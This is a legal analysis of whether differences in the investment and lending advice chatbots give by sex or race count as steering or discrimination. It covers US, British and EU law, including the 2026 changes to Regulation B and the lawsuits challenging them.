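Steering is the practice in lending and housing law that most resembles biased advice. The Supreme Court describes how estate agents once helped keep American cities segregated by leading buyers to consider homes in racially homogeneous areas. Even if a Black family shown only houses in Black neighbourhoods found a good one, the agent wronged them by using their race to decide which houses they would see.

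This makes steering a useful comparison for portfolios. If steering is wrong because it narrows someone's choices based on a protected trait, we don't have to decide whether 60% in stocks is better than 90%. It would be enough that the chatbot presented cautious investments to women and ambitious ones to men. In lending, though, steering usually also involves a worse product. NCLC warns of creditors who advertise good loans to one group and guide others to more expensive subprime loans without considering whether each borrower is riskier.

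Advising a woman to hold 1.8 percentage points less in the same equity funds bears little resemblance to steering, because it hardly narrows her choices. DeepSeek recommended a much larger bond share for a Black man's household, which would be a better example if repeated prompts confirmed it. GPT-4o's advice to invented people in India comes closest to steering, because it mentioned risky assets more often to men and debt more often to women.

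The comparison is imperfect because an estate agent can hide some of the houses for sale, while a chatbot's user can ask about any investment or consult another source. An agent may also profit from steering, whereas the company behind a general-purpose chatbot usually earns nothing from the portfolios the chatbot recommends. But a woman who doesn't know that a more ambitious plan exists is unlikely to ask for it, and she never sees the answer a man would have received.

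### Justifications and alternatives

If a difference in advice counts as adverse, a developer would have to justify the practice behind it. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that business necessity is a defence to disparate impact but not to intentional discrimination, so a developer would want a court to see a label effect as the side effect of a neutral system.

The author effect can be defended on the grounds that good advice must respond to what people write. A model that ignored a user's fear of losing money would be a bad adviser. This argument strongly supports responding to stated preferences but only weakly supports responding to vocabulary. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required tests to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, applies the same requirement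 to AI hiring tools in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that any screening device must measure what the job requires. By the same standard, anything that changes the portfolio a chatbot recommends should measure something the portfolio ought to depend on.

A developer could collect evidence on this by asking a sample of users to complete a good risk questionnaire after writing their prompts, then checking whether the features that lower the recommended equity share also predict caution. If women who mention groceries were no more cautious than other women, the justification would fail. Later behaviour would be more convincing than a questionnaire. Investors who sell everything in a crash were probably holding too much stock, so records of those sales could be used the way missed payments are used in the outcome test for loans. However,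 few people experience a crash soon after asking a chatbot for advice, and those who sell may have other reasons.

How much evidence the developer would need is disputed. Duke Power lost because its requirements had no demonstrated relationship to performance. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Under that reading, almost any feature of a general-purpose chatbot would pass. Under the older approach, a developer that had never studied why its model reacts to certain words would be in much the same position as Duke Power.

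The last step is to look for an alternative that works as well but produces a smaller gap between groups. A developer could instruct the model to disregard identity, though such instructions had mixed results in the loan experiments. It could also use software to reduce each request to a list of financial facts and stated preferences before the model gives advice. That would remove names and style, but it might also remove relevant details, such as a worry about an ageing parent.

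Asking every user about risk tolerance before recommending a portfolio is a more promising alternative, although some users may leave instead of answering. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, a reasonable doubt about the alternative's cost or effectiveness would defeat the claim. A developer could settle that doubt cheaply by asking the question in a random half of conversations, then comparing how many users left in each half and how well the advice suited those who stayed.

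Telling the model to recommend 1.8 percentage points more stock whenever the user is a woman would close the average gap, but it would itself be disparate treatment. It would also move women whose advice was already right away from their best stock share. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court told lower courts to remove the offending practice and to prefer race-neutral remedies. Having the chatbot ask every user the same question meets that requirement, unlike a correction that depends on the user's sex.

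## Which laws reach financial advice from a model

Most of the laws behind these lending tests do not cover investment advice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, applies to creditors and the people who seek credit from them. It covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds two years later. NCLC notes that the Act covers business loans as well as consumer loans. Because a portfolio is not a loan, a chatbot could recommend less stock to women than to men without violating the Act. The Fair Housing Act also applies to lending, but only to home loans.

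US law therefore treats the same model differently depending on who runs it and what it does.

| Source of the advice | Law on credit discrimination | Law on investment advice |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Usually does not apply, unless it refers users to lenders | Unsettled |
| Bank's loan assistant | Applies | Does not apply, unless it also recommends investments |
| Registered robo-adviser | Does not apply, unless it also arranges loans | Applies |
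| Human adviser using a model | Does not apply, unless the adviser also arranges loans | Applies, and the adviser and firm stay responsible |

Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, bans discrimination and discouragement by creditors. For those bans, "creditor" includes anyone who regularly refers people to lenders or offers to choose lenders for them. A chatbot company that began sending users to particular lenders could therefore come under the bans even if it made no loans.

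Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, applies beyond credit and gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. A client who paid for advice could sue under it, but would have to prove intentional discrimination. The law does not cover sex, the only trait for which GPT-5.2's investment advice showed a clear label effect.

### The 2026 change to lending law

Regulation B recognized claims of disparate impact until July 21, 2026, when a rule rejecting such claims took effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, had published the rule on April 22.

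The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives the Act's wording as the agency's main reason. In employment and housing law, the Supreme Court has relied on phrases about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The Act has no such phrase and only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait. Regulators had based the old rule on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976, which referred to *Griggs*. The CFPB concluded that those reports could not make up for the missing wording.

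The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Objectors replied that the section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans also has no phrase about effects, but the Supreme Court still accepted disparate-impact claims under it in *Inclusive Communities*. The CFPB answered that the same section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if such claims did not exist, and that the credit law has no such exemption.

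Objectors also pointed to the credit law's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional and so seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the provision could instead distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. Neither reading is absurd. Before the rule, two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the law, and two had assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible. The CFPB gave these decisions little weight because the courts had barely analysed the law's text.

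Objectors also argued that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated credit models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The CFPB replied that such claims could burden AI developers and make it harder to use models to expand credit. It also feared that lenders would start considering race to avoid unequal results.

The mortgage experiments suggest that this fear does not apply to every remedy. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" closed its approval gap without favouring anyone by race. A lender that ignored such an easy fix risked losing a disparate-impact case under the old rule. The new rule gives lenders less reason to look for a fix if the gap comes from a neutral detail such as an applicant's neighbourhood or university. A lender could still be liable for disparate treatment if it lets "Race: Black" affect its model's decisions.

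### Proxies, age and discouragement

The new rule still prohibits lenders from deliberately using proxies for a protected trait. Some commenters asked whether a statistical gap alone could ever prove intentional discrimination. Others asked whether lenders could keep checking their own lending with proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' race or sex from other information. The CFPB left the first question to the courts and said the second needed more detailed guidance than a regulation should contain.

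The second question matters for anyone testing a model on real applications because, outside mortgage lending, lenders often don't know an applicant's race. A counterfactual audit avoids this problem because the tester chooses the identity cue.

Lending rules treat age differently from other protected traits. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as a predictor, but it may not count an older applicant's age against them. It may not use any other protected trait. A lender that has not validated its system statistically may consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness. A lender that charged 70-year-olds more than 30-year-olds, as GPT-4 Turbo recommended in the mortgage experiment, would have trouble defending those rates.

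The 2026 rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. A statement now violates the ban only if the lender knows or should know that it would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The rule still prohibits telling a retired person not to bother applying and using an interview script that discourages a protected group. A bank's instructions to its chatbot could plausibly count as such a script.

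By contrast, the rule expressly allows lenders to encourage people to improve their financial literacy. Suppose a bank's loan assistant suggested this to women more often than to men. A woman could hardly challenge the suggestion as discouragement, because it does not imply that the bank would refuse her for being a woman. She might still have a claim for disparate treatment if she had applied for a loan and the assistant made the suggestion because of her stated sex.

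Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count as discouragement by themselves.

### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two fair-lending consultancies sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the agency exceeded its authority and did not follow the required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director, a challenge that could invalidate the rule without settling what the Act means.

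Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, points out that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been subject to it since July 21. The two sides will be filing written arguments until January 12, 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

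The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on October 29, this time in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, gives the objectors' practical case, citing evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. An NCLC director adds that discrimination now sometimes takes "new and disguised" forms in AI-based financial products. This evidence supports keeping a strong rule, but the court must decide what the 1974 Act permits, and current mortgage disparities do little to answer that question.

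### The trade commission and the housing department

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most kinds of companies, including those that make chatbots. One possible legal theory for such a case was that discrimination is itself an unfair practice, even outside lending. On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring claims based on that theory or on disparate impact. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that disparate-impact claims push businesses to make decisions based on race.

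For a general chatbot, this announcement may matter more than the CFPB's rule, because the theory the FTC abandoned could apply even when no loan was involved. The FTC will still pursue disparate treatment in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It could presumably also act against a company that falsely advertised its advice as free of gender bias, since that would be ordinary deception. The policy does not override state law, and it does not bind the FTC, so a later commission could reverse it.

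Housing law has changed less. On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules, arguing that courts should interpret the Fair Housing Act. In late April, Lehman (2026) still described this as a proposal in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Even if the department deletes the rules, *Inclusive Communities* will continue to allow disparate-impact claims. A bank that used a model for both mortgages and credit cards could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages, while the CFPB's rule rejects one over the cards.

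### State law

States can go further than federal law, as New Jersey did when its Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate-impact rule on December 15, 2025. The rule covers employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. In *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, Lee (2026) reports that the association's lawyers consider it the broadest and most aggressive system of its kind in the country.

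Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarizes the complaint. According to the association, the rule lets a person challenging a lender use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap between groups is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked, whereas federal law requires the plaintiff to propose one. State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending.

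The association argues that lenders could comply safely only by considering race, which federal law forbids. This is a serious objection to a rule that lets even a tiny gap start a case, because any large lender will have some gaps. The objection is weaker against remedies that treat everyone alike, such as removing neighbourhood data from a prompt. This account of the rule comes from one side, and no judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case in early September.

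The New Jersey rule might also reach investment advice, because it covers public accommodations and contracting. A firm that sells advice to the public contracts with its clients, and a chatbot that anyone can use resembles a business open to the public. But nobody appears to have tested this argument in court.

California law provides a firmer basis for a claim about sex. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires all business establishments to give people full and equal services, whatever their sex or race. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the California Supreme Court ruled against sex-based discounts for women at car washes and nightclubs, even though the amounts were small and the businesses meant no insult. A claim under this law generally requires intentional discrimination, so it would be stronger against a company that adds customers' sex to its model's input than against one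 whose model's advice varies with a user's vocabulary.

States also enforce their laws against lenders that use automated models. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, over claims that included unlawful racial disparities from its automated underwriting. A national lender that drops its checks because of the CFPB's rule could still face enforcement by individual states.

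### What investment law requires

Investment law regulates the quality of the advice each customer receives. A robo-adviser registered under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 has a fiduciary duty to its clients, meaning it must act in their best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, expects an adviser to form a reasonable understanding of a client's objectives before recommending anything.

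Brokers follow a different SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, when they make recommendations to ordinary customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given its risks, rewards and costs. The broker judges this using the customer's "investment profile". FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has a suitability rule that uses the same profile for recommendations that Regulation Best Interest does not cover.

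The profile includes the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. It does not include sex or race. The list is close to what life-cycle theory implies. Lending law allows lenders to use age only within limits, but an investment adviser who ignored age could be giving bad advice.

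The last item on the list is any other information the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. "I am a woman" could count, so the rules do not forbid an adviser to consider it. But the adviser still needs a reasonable basis for the recommendation, and a customer's sex is a poor basis for one that conflicts with her stated risk tolerance.

These rules would catch some of the differences found in studies of human advisers. The undiversified advice that Hong Kong planners gave more often to women is hard to defend under a best-interest standard. Smaller gaps would usually go undetected. Suppose a broker's model recommends 61.7% in stocks to a man and 59.9% to a woman with the same profile. Both portfolios could be suitable, so an examiner would notice the difference only by comparing the two files.

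A human adviser who consults a model has the same duties as one who does not. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply when they use generative AI, including tools they buy from other companies. An adviser who copied a cautious portfolio from a chatbot would need to check it against the client's profile.

### When a general chatbot counts as an adviser

Under the Advisers Act, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Index funds are securities, and SEC staff have long taken the view that advice on whether to hold securities or other kinds of assets can qualify, even if it names no particular fund. Advice to keep 70% of savings in stock funds would therefore probably count as advice about securities, while help with a grocery budget would not.

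It is less clear whether the company receives compensation for the advice. A ChatGPT subscriber pays a monthly fee, but that fee covers help with everything from recipes to software. The SEC interprets compensation broadly, so a separate fee for financial advice may not be necessary. The company could argue that it is in the business of providing a general tool, and that the user chose to ask about money. That argument is weaker if the company advertises its chatbot as a financial planner or connects it to users' investment accounts.

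The Act also excludes genuine publications of general circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters, largely because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that recommends a portfolio after reading someone's age, pay and savings gives much more personal advice. No court or SEC rule appears to have settled whether a general-purpose chatbot is an adviser. If it is not, the user has no right to suitable advice and, in most cases, no federal protection against getting different advice because of sex.

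### Britain: equality law covers the service

Britain's Equality Act 2010 bars anyone who provides a service to the public, free or paid, from discriminating in providing it on the basis of traits including sex and race. Financial advice is a service, so the Act can cover a chatbot that neither lends money nor counts as a regulated adviser. It is less certain how far the Act reaches an American company with users in Britain.

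British law also makes intent less of an obstacle to a claim. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and a good motive is no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was sex discrimination because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

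A label experiment provides this kind of evidence. The claimant would still have to show that the more cautious advice was less favourable. If they did, the provider generally could not excuse the advice by showing that its guess about the average woman was accurate. A provider can, however, justify indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, by showing that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

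The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, defines investment advice more narrowly than the SEC does. To be regulated, advice generally has to concern a particular investment, so "put 60% in stock funds" is usually unregulated generic advice, while recommending a named fund can be regulated. Firms that give regulated advice must ask about a customer's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives, which again include neither sex nor race.

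Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, including groups that share a protected trait. This expectation is part of its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. A British bank with an investment chatbot therefore has a regulatory reason to compare the advice the chatbot gives men and women. The American suitability rules don't give brokers that reason.

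### The European Union: insurance prices and credit scores

EU law prohibits race discrimination in the supply of goods and services under a 2000 directive, and sex discrimination under one from 2004. The 2004 directive barred insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but it let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the best-known case about finance, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exception with effect from December 21, 2012, because it had no time limit, which conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment.

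The judgment is the closest European parallel to the argument over accurate group inference. Insurers had data showing that women live longer and that young women have fewer car accidents than young men, but they lost the right to price by sex. However, the Court was reviewing an exception in an insurance law and did not decide whether an adviser may mention that women live longer.

The ban even makes sex relevant to some good advice. An annuity is insurance that turns savings into an income for life. If a man and a woman of the same age must get the same income for the same price, the annuity is worth more on average to the woman because she is likely to live longer. An adviser who pointed this out would be explaining a consequence of equal pricing.

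The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. It also classifies systems that set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. A bank's loan assistant that scored applicants would fall under these rules. The high-risk list does not include investment advice, so the rules would not cover a chatbot that only recommended portfolios.

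The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its duties on credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, to allow time for technical standards.
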